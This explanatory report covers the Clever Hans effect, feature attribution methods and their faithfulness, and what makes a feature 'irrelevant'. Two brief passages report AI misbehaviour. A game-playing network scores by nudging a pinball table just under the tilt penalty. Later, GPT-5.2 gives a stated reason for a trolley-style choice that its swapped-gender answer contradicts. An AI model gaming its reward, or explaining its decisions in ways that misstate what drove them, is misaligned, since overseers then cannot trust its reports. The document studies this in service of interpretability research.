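# When a faithful explanation shows a model using features that people consider irrelevant

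## Clever Hans, features and faithful explanations

Machine-learning models, which are computer programs that learn a task from examples, sometimes reach right answers in ways nobody intended. Researchers have methods for finding out which parts of an input a model relied on, and these occasionally show, correctly, that it relied on something people consider irrelevant to the task. One name for this pattern is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin that appeared to do arithmetic in the early 1900s.

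### The horse and his questioners

Hans was a horse owned by a Mr von Osten, a former mathematics teacher who exhibited him daily for free. Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911) describes how Hans tapped out numbers with his right forefoot. Asked for two fifths plus a half, he tapped nine and then ten, for nine tenths. He knew the calendar, and he spelled words using a table that gave each letter a pair of numbers. He also answered strangers while his owner was away, which made deliberate trickery seem unlikely. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, found no intentional signals and none of the unintentional ones that animal trainers knew about.

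Carl Stumpf, a Berlin psychologist who had taken part in the commission, began a closer investigation that October. His co-worker Pfungst ran the experiments, first varying what the questioner knew. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew which number card he was looking at, but in only 8% of 49 trials when nobody present knew. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 of 31 right. When the two men repeated each problem knowing the answer, he got 29 of 31. The two kinds of trial alternated, so tiredness or unwillingness could not explain the failures.

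Hans was evidently getting help from the questioner, and the next step was to find out which sense he used. With large blinders on, he answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner (56 trials) and 6% when he could not (35 trials). In 11 more trials, nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner. An earlier test with smaller blinders had left far more of these doubtful cases, and Hans got most of them right. Von Osten counted them as trials in which the horse could not see the questioner, which made it seem that Hans did not need his eyes.

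By then Pfungst had spotted the signal. After asking a question, people unknowingly leaned forward very slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the number they expected, their heads jerked up slightly, also without their knowing, and Hans stopped. Stumpf concluded that von Osten was probably not a fraud, and described how he was genuinely surprised, and enraged at the horse, when Hans failed the first tests with blinders.

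In the last stage, Pfungst produced the behaviour on purpose. If he stooped slightly, Hans began to tap, whether or not anyone had asked a question. Lowering the head a little, with the body still upright, was enough in 29 of 30 trials. When Pfungst asked for three plus four but held still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped fourteen times. The speed of the tapping depended on how far the questioner leaned. Von Osten leaned further when the answer was a large number, so Hans tapped faster, which admirers had taken as a sign of intelligence.

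The signal was a good guide to the right answer whenever the questioner knew the answer, which was nearly always the case at ordinary exhibitions. More exhibitions of the same kind would have produced more right answers without showing how Hans got them.

### Training, labels and features

A model can be in much the same position as Hans because of how developers train it. In supervised learning, they collect many inputs and label each with the answer the model should learn to predict, such as "horse" for a photograph. Training then gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the average error small. The error measures how far the output *f(x)* for an input *x* is from the label *y*, regardless of how the model arrived at that output.

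A feature is any property of an input that a model can compute and use, whether or not people can see it. In a photograph of a horse, the outline of the mane is a feature, and so is the colour of the background or a faint regularity in the pixels. If a feature correlates with the label "horse" in the training examples, a model can make fewer errors by using it, even if the feature has nothing to do with horses.

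Developers test a trained model on examples they held back from training. A common score is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case, such as a picture with a horse, above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the model's outputs, so two models can have the same AUROC but use different features. If the held-back examples come from the same collection as the training examples, they usually contain the same accidental correlations.

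### The caption on the horse pictures

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes such an accident in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. One model it examines is a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of an image as a long list of numbers and draws a simple boundary between "horse" and "not horse". The other is a deep neural network, which passes the image through many layers of computation. The network was clearly better overall, across the twenty kinds of object in the collection, but the two were nearly level on horses. Average precision on horses, another score based on ranking, was about 82% for the network and 80% for the Fisher vector classifier.

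To see what the scores were based on, the researchers computed heatmaps, pictures that mark the regions contributing most to an output. The network's heatmaps marked the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's often marked the lower left corner, where a small caption gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had similar captions. The people who assembled the collection had not noticed them, and it seems the many researchers who used it had not either.

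A heatmap alone would only have raised suspicion, but Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the pictures. When they removed the caption from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the caption onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified it as a horse. Pfungst had tested Hans in the same way, showing that his performance failed without the cue and returned when only the cue was supplied.

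The classifier had several ways of recognising horses, although short accounts usually mention only the caption. Four fifths of the horse pictures had no caption. Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted the heatmaps into groups by similarity and found that two of the classifier's strategies relied on the caption (one in upright pictures, one in wide ones), one on the horse with its rider, and one on hurdles and other show-jumping equipment. The same sorting showed that the network also used an irrelevant feature. It recognised some aeroplanes partly by the strips of plain blue at the picture's edge, which software had added to make the image square. A manual inspection of the heatmaps had missed this.

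Only the Fisher vector model picked up the caption. The researchers point to its design, which treats areas of the picture separately and so makes it easy to exploit whichever area best matches the label. The network had also trained on ImageNet before it saw any PASCAL pictures. ImageNet is a much larger collection with categories for zebras and sorrel horses, so the network already had features for horse-shaped animals.

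Later work has found the effect well beyond this one benchmark. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026), a review, collects examples from text, speech and medical imaging. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) found that the effect is also widespread in models that learn from unlabelled data. Many other AI systems are now built on such models.

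### How an attribution is computed

A heatmap is one way to display an attribution, an explanation that scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output. The parts can be pixels or patches of an image, or words or fragments of words in a text. Several methods can produce these scores, and they measure somewhat different things.

A gradient method scores each pixel by how fast the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. This rate is the partial derivative of *f(x)* with respect to the pixel, and a computer can obtain it for every pixel in one backward pass through the model. The larger the derivative, ignoring its sign, the higher the pixel's score. Lapuschkin and colleagues object that this measures what would alter the output, which may differ from what produced it. They tried the method on a network that plays Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces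 a ball off a paddle. The high scores fell around the ball rather than on it, where the ball would have had to be to change the network's estimate most.

The other approach is to remove parts of the input. The researcher covers one patch of the picture, runs the model again and scores the patch by how far the output drops, then repeats this for every patch. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the same approach for language models, where one word at a time is deleted, masked or replaced. The approach is easy to understand but slow, and Pathak and colleagues warn that the alterations can introduce artefacts. A photograph with a grey square in it may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

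The horse heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's output among the input pixels instead of testing changes to the input. It starts with the final score, *f(x)*, and works back through the model, splitting each unit's share among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. The pixels' shares add up to *f(x)*.

These methods can disagree even about a trivial model. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a picture contains a caption, a mane or both, and 0 otherwise. If a picture has both, removing either one leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough. A method that removes one feature at a time therefore scores both as zero, although the model responds to each. A method that divides the output among the features must give at least one of them a nonzero score.

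### Faithful and plausible

There are two separate ways to judge an attribution. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model relies on, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for conflating the two, which they considered dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust the prediction for reasons that the model never used.

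Jacovi and Goldberg argue against checking an explanation by asking people whether it looks right or whether it helps them. People who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. To show that an explanation can help users without matching the model, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights would go with right answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model worked.

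A test of faithfulness has to involve the model. In an erasure test, the researcher deletes the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and checks that the output changes, or deletes the lowest-ranked parts and checks that it doesn't. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) ran a similar test in *Analyzing Classifiers*, an earlier paper from the same group on the same two kinds of classifier. They disturbed regions of an image with random noise, and the Fisher vector classifier's output fell faster when they followed the order of the heatmap scores than when they followed a random order.

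Passing such a test does not make an explanation completely faithful. An explanation simplifies what the model does, so it will misdescribe the model on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and would prefer that researchers report how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

The explanation that highlights the horse caption has high faithfulness and low plausibility. A developer who kept only the explanations that looked sensible would have discarded the informative one.

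### What could be wrong

People who meet an explanation like this tend to reason in three steps:

1. The explanation is faithful, so the model really does use the feature.
2. Competent people judge the feature irrelevant to the task.
3. So something is wrong.

In this report, an *unexpected feature* is one that fits the first two steps. The term leaves open whether the feature is actually relevant. The third step is much vaguer than it sounds, because the fault could lie in one or more of several places.

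The fault could lie in the explanation, in which case the first step was mistaken. Captions are conspicuous, and Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found in *Feature salience* that common attribution methods highlight watermarks whether or not the model has learned to use them. For the horse classifier, the edited pictures largely rule this out, because they show that the caption changes the output without relying on a heatmap.

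The problem could lie in the data. Horses have no inherent connection to photo captions, but someone assembled a collection in which the two often appeared together. Lapuschkin and colleagues acknowledge that the caption was good evidence of a horse within that collection. Similarly, when a hospital treats sicker patients, the marks its scanner leaves on their images can become associated with illness.

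The problem may also lie in the rule the model has learned, even when the data contain no accidental patterns. The same researchers studied a network that plays a pinball video game. Its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers, because the network had learned to steer the ball by nudging the table gently enough to avoid the penalty for tilting. It scored very well. Whether it was cheating depends on what its developers wanted, which the score only partly captured.

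People could also be wrong about which features are irrelevant. To judge this, they need some idea of what the answer should depend on, and they do not always have one. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that in such cases people may learn something from an explanation of a model they have good reason to trust. They cite a classifier that finds splice sites, the points where cells cut and rejoin their copies of genes. Researchers used explanations of the classifier to learn which patterns in the genetic sequence were decisive.

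Whether relying on the caption is a problem depends on how the prediction is used. The caption helps the classifier sort the PASCAL photographs into those with horses and those without. The same classifier would be dangerous in a car that has to stop for horses on the road, even though its parameters, its training data and the explanation of its outputs would be unchanged.

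## Whether the explanation describes the model at all

Arguing over whether a feature is irrelevant is pointless until it is clear that the model relies on it. A heatmap alone may not establish this, because it may highlight a caption simply for standing out in the image.

### A watermark on cats and dogs

Clark and colleagues set up an experiment in which they knew which models had learned to use an irrelevant feature. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection. In the first, they put a translucent watermark over the upper part of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so the watermark was good evidence of a dog. In the second, half the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it carried no information about the label. The third had no watermarks.

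They trained convolutional neural networks, a standard design for recognising images, on each version and tested every network on all three. These are the average AUROC scores:

| Training pictures | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested with no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Watermark on half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
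| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the top row had learned to use the watermark. Their AUROC was 0.92 when the watermark was associated with dogs, and 0.79 when it was equally common on cats and dogs. On pictures with no watermark, it was 0.86, which is higher than 0.79 probably because the missing watermark pushed every picture towards "cat" to a similar degree. That leaves the ranking of the pictures largely intact, and AUROC depends only on the ranking.

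The researchers then made two copies of each test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and ran five attribution methods on both: deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the horse heatmaps. For each heatmap, they divided the average score inside the watermark's area by the average score over the whole picture. A ratio of 1 means that the two averages were equal.

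The ratio was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, regardless of which pictures the network had trained on. If the attributions had reflected what the networks had learned, the ratio would have been high for networks that had learned to use the watermark and much lower for the rest. Instead, networks that had never seen a watermark in training gave the highest ratios of all. Depending on the method, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether it had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% or 3%. The effect of training was statistically reliable and in the right direction, but far too small to help someone reading a single heatmap.

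The attributions seemed to follow the look of the picture. A simple edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained model, gave similar results. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour scale reversed, so that higher numbers stood for darker pixels. The pictures showed the same things and the networks were about as accurate as before, but with Gradient SHAP and one of the relevance propagation variants, adding the watermark now *lowered* the ratio. In another experiment, they changed the lightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles. With every method except deconvolution, brighter pictures got higher scores for lightness, whether or not the network had learned to use lightness as a clue.

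The experiment tested only one type of network and ran the attribution methods on their default settings. A watermark can also affect a network's output without serving as evidence of a dog. The networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean pictures but 0.87 and 0.85 on the two sets with watermarks, so the unfamiliar mark must have changed some of their outputs. The networks trained on the evenly spread watermark may have used it as a suppressor, a feature that carries no information about the label but helps a model remove noise from another feature. Some of the highlighting may therefore have been accurate, but it still could not show a developer which networks had learned to associate the watermark with dogs.

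### What remains of the horse case

Clark and colleagues used the same relevance propagation settings as the horse study and question what that study's heatmaps proved. Given their results, a heatmap might have highlighted a caption even if the classifier didn't rely on it, so the heatmap is much weaker evidence that the classifier did.

This criticism does not apply to the edited pictures, which are separate evidence. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested a picture of a car in a meadow with and without the added caption. Without the caption, the classifier did not detect a horse, so the meadow was not responsible for the horse detection in the captioned picture.

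The caption's conspicuousness alone would also not explain why it stood out in the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps but not in the neural network's. Removing the caption left the network's heatmap unchanged. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the two kinds of model required different rules for dividing up the output. The heatmaps probably contained some information about the classifier, but the edits were needed to establish that.

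Many other published cases aren't supported by such edits. Clark and colleagues want researchers to re-examine studies in which attributions appeared to work, including medical studies. Brain lesions, for example, often stand out from the tissue around them, so a heatmap could mark them correctly without revealing anything about the model.

### Earlier warnings

Researchers have doubted heatmaps since they first became popular. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so any heatmap that depends on that learning should change. Plain gradient maps did change. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on its way back through the network, gave almost the same map as before.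 Integrated Gradients was in between, because the positive and negative values in its maps soon bore no relation to the original ones, but a person looking at the map for a photograph of a bird could still make out the bird.

In a second test, the same researchers trained a network on handwritten digits with shuffled labels. The network memorised the false labels and did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as it might for a network trained on the correct labels. A method that fails these tests is no use for finding out what a model has learned, but passing them shows only that the heatmap depends on the model in some way.

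In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label only because of how the data were collected. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and pictures of dogs, and planted one of three signals in the training pictures for a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a model relied on the signal, they added it to pictures that the model had put in other classes. They counted the model as relying on the signal if it then moved more than 85% of these pictures to the class with the planted signal, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

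The attributions could reveal the tag and the stripes but not the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag in normal models, even though a direct test had shown that the tag rarely changed those models' answers. This is stronger evidence of false alarms than the cat and dog experiment, where the watermark may have had some effect on every network.

Adebayo and Muelly's team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Each saw one of three types of explanation or none. Among people who did not know about the planted signal, no type of explanation led to a clear rejection of the faulty classifier. Among those who did know, only one type did. It measures how strongly the output depends on a concept, such as stripes, that the user must specify beforehand. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores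 (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be able to reveal shortcuts nobody suspected.

### Why a score cannot settle the question

Part of the difficulty is mathematical. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves results about attribution methods that are "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if its feature scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a set of comparison inputs, called the baseline. A method is linear if, when the model adds together a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one, and SHAP averages a feature's contribution across different combinations of the other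 features.

A model with only one feature can show the problem. Suppose the feature is the brightness of a picture's caption, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the baseline and is 0.5 in the picture being explained. Because there are no other features, completeness requires this feature's score to equal the model's output for the picture minus the model's average output.

- Model A always outputs 0.5. The score is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.
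- Model B outputs the brightness itself. The score is again 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, although any change in brightness changes the output.
- Model C outputs 1 if the brightness is between 0.4 and 0.6, and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 0.2, so the score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, although a slight change in brightness does nothing.

A score of zero therefore does not show that the model ignores the caption, and a high score does not show that a small change to the caption would matter. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this holds far beyond toy models. If a class of models is flexible enough, as neural networks generally are, then for any score and any behaviour near the input, some model in the class has both. So no rule for interpreting the score is guaranteed to beat a coin toss. In the worst case, the probability of correctly identifying a model that depends on the feature, plus the probability of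 correctly identifying one that does not, is at most 1.

Real models might be easier to explain than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Simpler methods, such as plain gradients, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. However, the image tests were about single pixels, which are harder for these methods than a whole caption.

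The scores in the example are also correct, because Model C's output is 0.8 above its average. The mistake is to treat them as predictions of what the model would do if the caption changed.

### Planted marks that explanations did find

Some explanation methods have done well at finding marks in medical images. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction to between 0% and 100% of the training and test X-rays that showed the condition. The more images they marked, the better the classifiers scored, until the score was nearly perfect, so no one could have spotted the problem from the scores alone.

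The researchers then checked how much of the mark fell within the top 10% of pixels in each explanation. SHAP and Attri-Net did best. Attri-Net is a classifier that makes a map for each disease and then predicts from those maps, so the explanation is part of the calculation. SHAP was extremely good at finding the tag but did poorly on the bright lines, probably because it scores whole patches of the image and a small tag fits inside a patch. Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the training data had contained the mark, which fits its failure in the 2018 tests.

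This success conflicts less with the cat and dog results than it seems to. The version of SHAP in the X-ray study covers patches of the image and reruns the model to measure how the output changes, while Gradient SHAP, which Clark and colleagues tested, relies on gradients. The X-ray study also included only images for which adding the mark had flipped the prediction, so it shows that SHAP can find a mark that affects the prediction, but not how often SHAP would highlight one that doesn't. Sun and colleagues also knew where the marks were, which a developer looking for an unknown fault would not.

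### Changing the feature and measuring the output

The most direct way to find out whether a model uses a feature is to change the feature and see what happens. Pfungst did this with Hans. For an image classifier, the steps are:

1. Describe the suspected feature precisely enough to edit it, for example "the caption in the lower left corner", and collect many inputs with and without it.
2. Make a copy of each input that differs only in this feature. Remove the feature where it is present and add it where it is absent.
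3. Run the same model on both versions, and subtract the output without the feature from the output with it. Average the differences, and count how often the prediction changes.
4. Make a similar edit that ought not to matter, such as altering a patch of the same size elsewhere, and compare the effects.

A large effect in step 3 and a small one in step 4 show, without a heatmap, that the model's output depends on the feature, at least for inputs like these.

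It is hard to change one thing without changing others, since the model may react to the edit itself. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reviews attempts to deal with this. One approach is to retrain the model on pictures with the same parts deleted, so that it has already been trained on such deletions. But the retrained model may use features that the original ignored. The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the answer, for example when deleting a horse leaves a horse-shaped hole. Other approaches fill the gap with plausible content or generate the whole picture again.

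Image-editing models now make realistic changes easy, but they may alter more than the user asked for. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) therefore measures how much the pixels change inside and outside the intended area. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes a control in which the editor processes a picture with no change requested, which exposes differences that come from the editing itself.

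Sometimes researchers can make a cleaner edit. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested their network's reliance on the blue strips in aeroplane pictures by changing how the software filled the edges. The photograph itself stayed the same, but the network's output changed considerably.

If the output does not change, the model may still use the feature, as in the example of the caption and the mane. Changing several features together helps, as does keeping only the suspected features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats removing and keeping features as separate measurements, which can give different results for the same explanation.

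Developers can't test everything this way. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that their simple procedure needs roughly 20,000 runs of the model to catch over 90% of models whose output moves by more than 1% when the pixels change by 5%. The procedure raises no false alarms, but it assumes a limit on how abruptly the output can change, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Developers therefore need some idea of what to test. Attributions can still suggest features, and so can programs that search for the smallest meaningful change that would alter a model's decision. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows one such program leaving the relevant part of a picture unchanged and making a watermark more opaque, which suggests that the classifier was using the watermark.

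Researchers can also test an explanation by intervening inside the model. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe an experiment in which the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. An analysis of its internal activity suggested that it first represented "Texas" and then produced "Austin". When the experimenters replaced the Texas representation with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap would probably not have had that effect if the analysis had been wrong.

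### Explanations in words

The explanations that language models write for their own answers also need independent checks. Šekrst and Geld point out that a text can contain enough information to identify a model's internal state while misdescribing what that state does. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help to predict behaviour. They asked 18 language models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had other models predict the answers for similar cases drawn from real data. Seeing the first model's explanation removed a net 11% to 37% of the predictors' errors. Most of that benefit remained when the explanation came from a different model that had given the same answer, with the figure only about 2 to 4 percentage points lower. Between 5% and 15% of the self-explanations led all five predictors to the wrong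 answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should carry straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry straight on, explaining that it would avoid taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

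## What it means to call a feature irrelevant

The edited horse pictures showed that the Fisher vector classifier responded to the caption, but not whether the caption was irrelevant to recognising horses, because people use "irrelevant" for several different objections to a feature. Research papers more often call such a feature "spurious", which is just as vague.

### Five complaints about a feature

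Someone who objects that a model relies on an irrelevant feature might mean any of these:

1. The feature has no statistical association with the label. Knowing its value does not change the chances of any answer, so a model that had only this feature could do no better than guess.
2. The feature has no causal link to the label. The two may occur together, but neither brings about the other.
3. The association does not hold on new data. It exists in the training examples but weakens or disappears in the cases the model meets later.
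4. A person doing the same task would not use the feature.
5. Using the feature is harmful, for example because it is unfair to some group of people, even if it predicts the label well.

Causation is a sensible standard for relevance only if effects of the label count as well as causes. A common test is that X causes Y if changing X changes Y. If a feature had to cause the label in this sense, much of the useful evidence in medicine would be irrelevant. A fever is evidence of an infection, but bringing the fever down does not cure the infection, because the fever is an effect. Similarly, painting out a horse's mane in an image does not turn the horse into another animal.

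Statisticians normally use "spurious" for a correlation without a causal link. Machine-learning researchers mostly mean something else, as Bell and Wang (2026) found in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. They searched a research database for the terms "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", read 65 papers closely to develop categories, and then applied them to 222 more. A paper could fall into several categories. Of the 287 papers, 44% invoked generalisation to unseen data, 36% relevance to the task, 28% harm, 18% likeness to human judgement, and only 4% causation.

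These figures are about how researchers justify their work in print, often loosely and to motivate a new method. Doctors or biologists may mean something different when they call a feature irrelevant. Bell and Wang also had to use judgement in assigning the categories, but that is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 44% to 4%. The categories don't include the complaint that a feature has no association with the label, presumably because the papers are about correlations, which are associations by definition.

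Calling a feature "not relevant to the task" mostly restates the complaint. Bell and Wang found that papers rarely define relevance, and that those about images tend to assume that the main object is relevant and the background is not. They give the example of an ImageNet photograph of a person posing with a freshly caught fish. Its label is "tench", the name of the fish. ImageNet's thousand categories include "scuba diver" but not "angler" or "person", so only the pixels showing the fish count as relevant. If the categories included "angler", the person in the same photograph would be relevant too.

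Several complaints can apply to the same feature, as Bell and Wang show with a pneumonia classifier that used a metal token in chest X-rays. The complaints can also conflict.

### Cows on grass, moonlight and tides

A classifier that has to tell cows from camels can do well by using the colour of the background, because people often photograph cows in pastures and camels in deserts. A classifier that does this will tend to mistake a cow on sand for a camel.

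A model could predict the tides from the brightness of moonlight, since the moon's phase affects both. The difference between high and low water is largest around the full and new moons, so the model would have to learn that very bright and very dark nights both go with large tides. Bell and Wang also use this example and suggest that such a model might do reasonably well.

| Reason for calling a feature irrelevant | Grass, for recognising cows | Moonlight, for predicting tides |
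|---|---|---|
| No association with the label | Relevant: photographs of cows often show grass | Relevant: brightness and tides both vary with the moon's phase |
| No causal link to the label | Irrelevant: a cow on sand is still a cow | Irrelevant: floodlights on a beach would not move the water |
| Association fails on new data | Relevant for similar farms, irrelevant for deserts | Relevant: the moon's cycle is very stable |
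| A person would not use it | Irrelevant: people look at the animal | Unclear: a sailor might look at the moon, but for its phase |
| Harmful to use | Depends on what the classifier is for | Relevant: no obvious harm |

Grass may partly explain why a cow is standing where it is, but it is not what makes the animal a cow. Whether using grass to recognize cows is harmful depends on the task. Mistakes hardly matter in sorting holiday photographs, but they could matter a great deal in a survey of cattle during a drought, when the pasture has turned brown.

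Neither moonlight nor grass has a causal link to the label it predicts, but moonlight will keep predicting tides for centuries, while grass fails to predict cows in photographs taken on a beach. The moon's orbit links moonlight to the tides, whereas the habits of farmers and photographers link grass to cows, and those habits vary from place to place. Chance can also produce an association. Bell and Wang describe a small sample in which air pollution seems to follow the phases of the moon, a pattern that disappears in a new sample. So the lack of a causal link does not determine whether a feature is reliable.

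An association can be real and still count as spurious. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of a classifier that separates water birds from land birds. Water birds do tend to be found near water, but the survey treats the background as spurious because the task is to recognise the bird. It distinguishes this from a correlation that the dataset introduces, such as a signature that appears mainly on pictures of one kind of bird. Grass behind cows is like the water behind the birds, and the horse caption is like the signature.

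*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that there is a trade-off, in the regression models it studies, between avoiding spurious features and keeping the error low on data like the training data. A developer who stops the cow classifier from using grass may therefore lose some accuracy on ordinary farm photographs. That loss may be worth accepting if the classifier will also have to recognise cows elsewhere.

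The result of comparing a model with people may depend on which people are studied. Bell and Wang point out that most psychological research has studied participants from Western, industrialised societies, and that some findings about visual perception differ substantially in other societies. Developers also often want a model to outperform people, which may require it to use features that people do not use.

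### Which new data?

Generalisation was the most common concern in Bell and Wang's sample, but saying that a feature doesn't generalise is incomplete without stating the range of cases. Any feature that is ever wrong will always fail on some set of cases. Suppose the outline of a cow identifies cows correctly in 95% of photographs. It would be wrong every time on a set drawn only from the other 5%, such as photographs of cows half hidden by a fence or plastic cows outside restaurants.

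Bell and Wang argue that if a correlation had to hold on every possible dataset, every correlation would be spurious. They draw an analogy with the "no free lunch" theorem, which says roughly that no learning method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems.

The claim that grass "generalises" is therefore too vague to be true or false. Someone could check the narrower claim that grass distinguishes cows from camels in summer photographs from European farms. Even a claim about moonlight must specify the conditions it covers, since a light meter on the beach would give the model misleading readings on cloudy nights.

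A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. Bell and Wang found that papers rarely specify under which shifts a feature should still predict the label. Some refer to "natural distribution shifts" or "real-world scenarios", which could mean photographs from another city or from another continent. A more precise proposal is that a feature should still predict the label after any intervention that leaves the label unchanged, such as moving the cow in a photograph to a beach. But applying this in general requires knowledge of the causal relationships in the data, which researchers almost never have.

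The choice of range depends on how people will use the model. So two people can agree on every fact about the grass but disagree about whether it is spurious, because one expects the model to be used on farms and the other expects it to be used anywhere in the world. Bell and Wang mention a proposal that developers, users and others with different interests should each help define the tests.

### An uninformative feature that improves predictions

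Grass and moonlight both carry some information about the label. A good model can also use a feature that carries none if the feature is a suppressor, which helps the model remove noise from another feature.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained the problem for brain research in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In a simplified version of their example, a classifier uses signals from two electrodes to work out whether a person is imagining moving the left hand or the right. One electrode picks up the relevant brain signal mixed with interference from the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the heartbeat.

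- The label *y* is −1 for the left hand and 1 for the right, and the two are equally likely.
- The interference *s* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4, so its standard deviation is 2. It is independent of *y*.
- The first electrode records *x₁* = *y* + *s*.
- The second electrode records *x₂* = *s*.

On its own, *x₂* is useless, because the heartbeat is the same whichever hand the person has in mind. A classifier that uses only *x₂* is right half the time.

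With only *x₁*, the best rule is to answer "right hand" when *x₁* is positive and "left hand" when it is negative. If the true label is 1, then *x₁* = 1 + *s*, which is positive when *s* is above −1. Because *s* is normally distributed and −1 is half a standard deviation below its mean, this happens 69% of the time. The same is true for the left hand, so the classifier is right 69% of the time overall.

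With both electrodes, the classifier can subtract one from the other:

*x₁* − *x₂* = (*y* + *s*) − *s* = *y*.

The answer is now always right. For example, if the label is 1 (the right hand) and the interference is −3, the first electrode records −2, which on its own suggests the left hand. The second electrode records −3, and subtracting that from −2 gives 1, the correct label.

A real electrode would measure the heartbeat with some error. Suppose the second one records *x₂* = *s* + *e*, where *e* is an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance 0.25. Subtracting all of *x₂* would now add this error to the result. The best estimate of *s* from *x₂* is 4/(4 + 0.25) times *x₂*, or about 0.94*x₂*, so the best weight on *x₂* is about −0.94. The remaining interference has a variance of 4 × 0.25/4.25, or about 0.24, and a standard deviation of about 0.49. It causes a mistake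 only when it exceeds 1 in the wrong direction, which happens about 2% of the time.

| Features available | Best rule | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| *x₂* only | Guess | 50% |
| *x₁* only | Sign of *x₁* | 69% |
| *x₁* and an imperfect *x₂* | Sign of *x₁* − 0.94*x₂* | 98% |
| *x₁* and a perfect *x₂* | Sign of *x₁* − *x₂* | 100% |

People can be right that a feature is uninformative but wrong that a good model should ignore it. For example, a cardiologist could correctly say that the heartbeat carries no information about which hand a person is imagining, but ignoring the heartbeat would reduce the classifier's accuracy from 100% to 69%.

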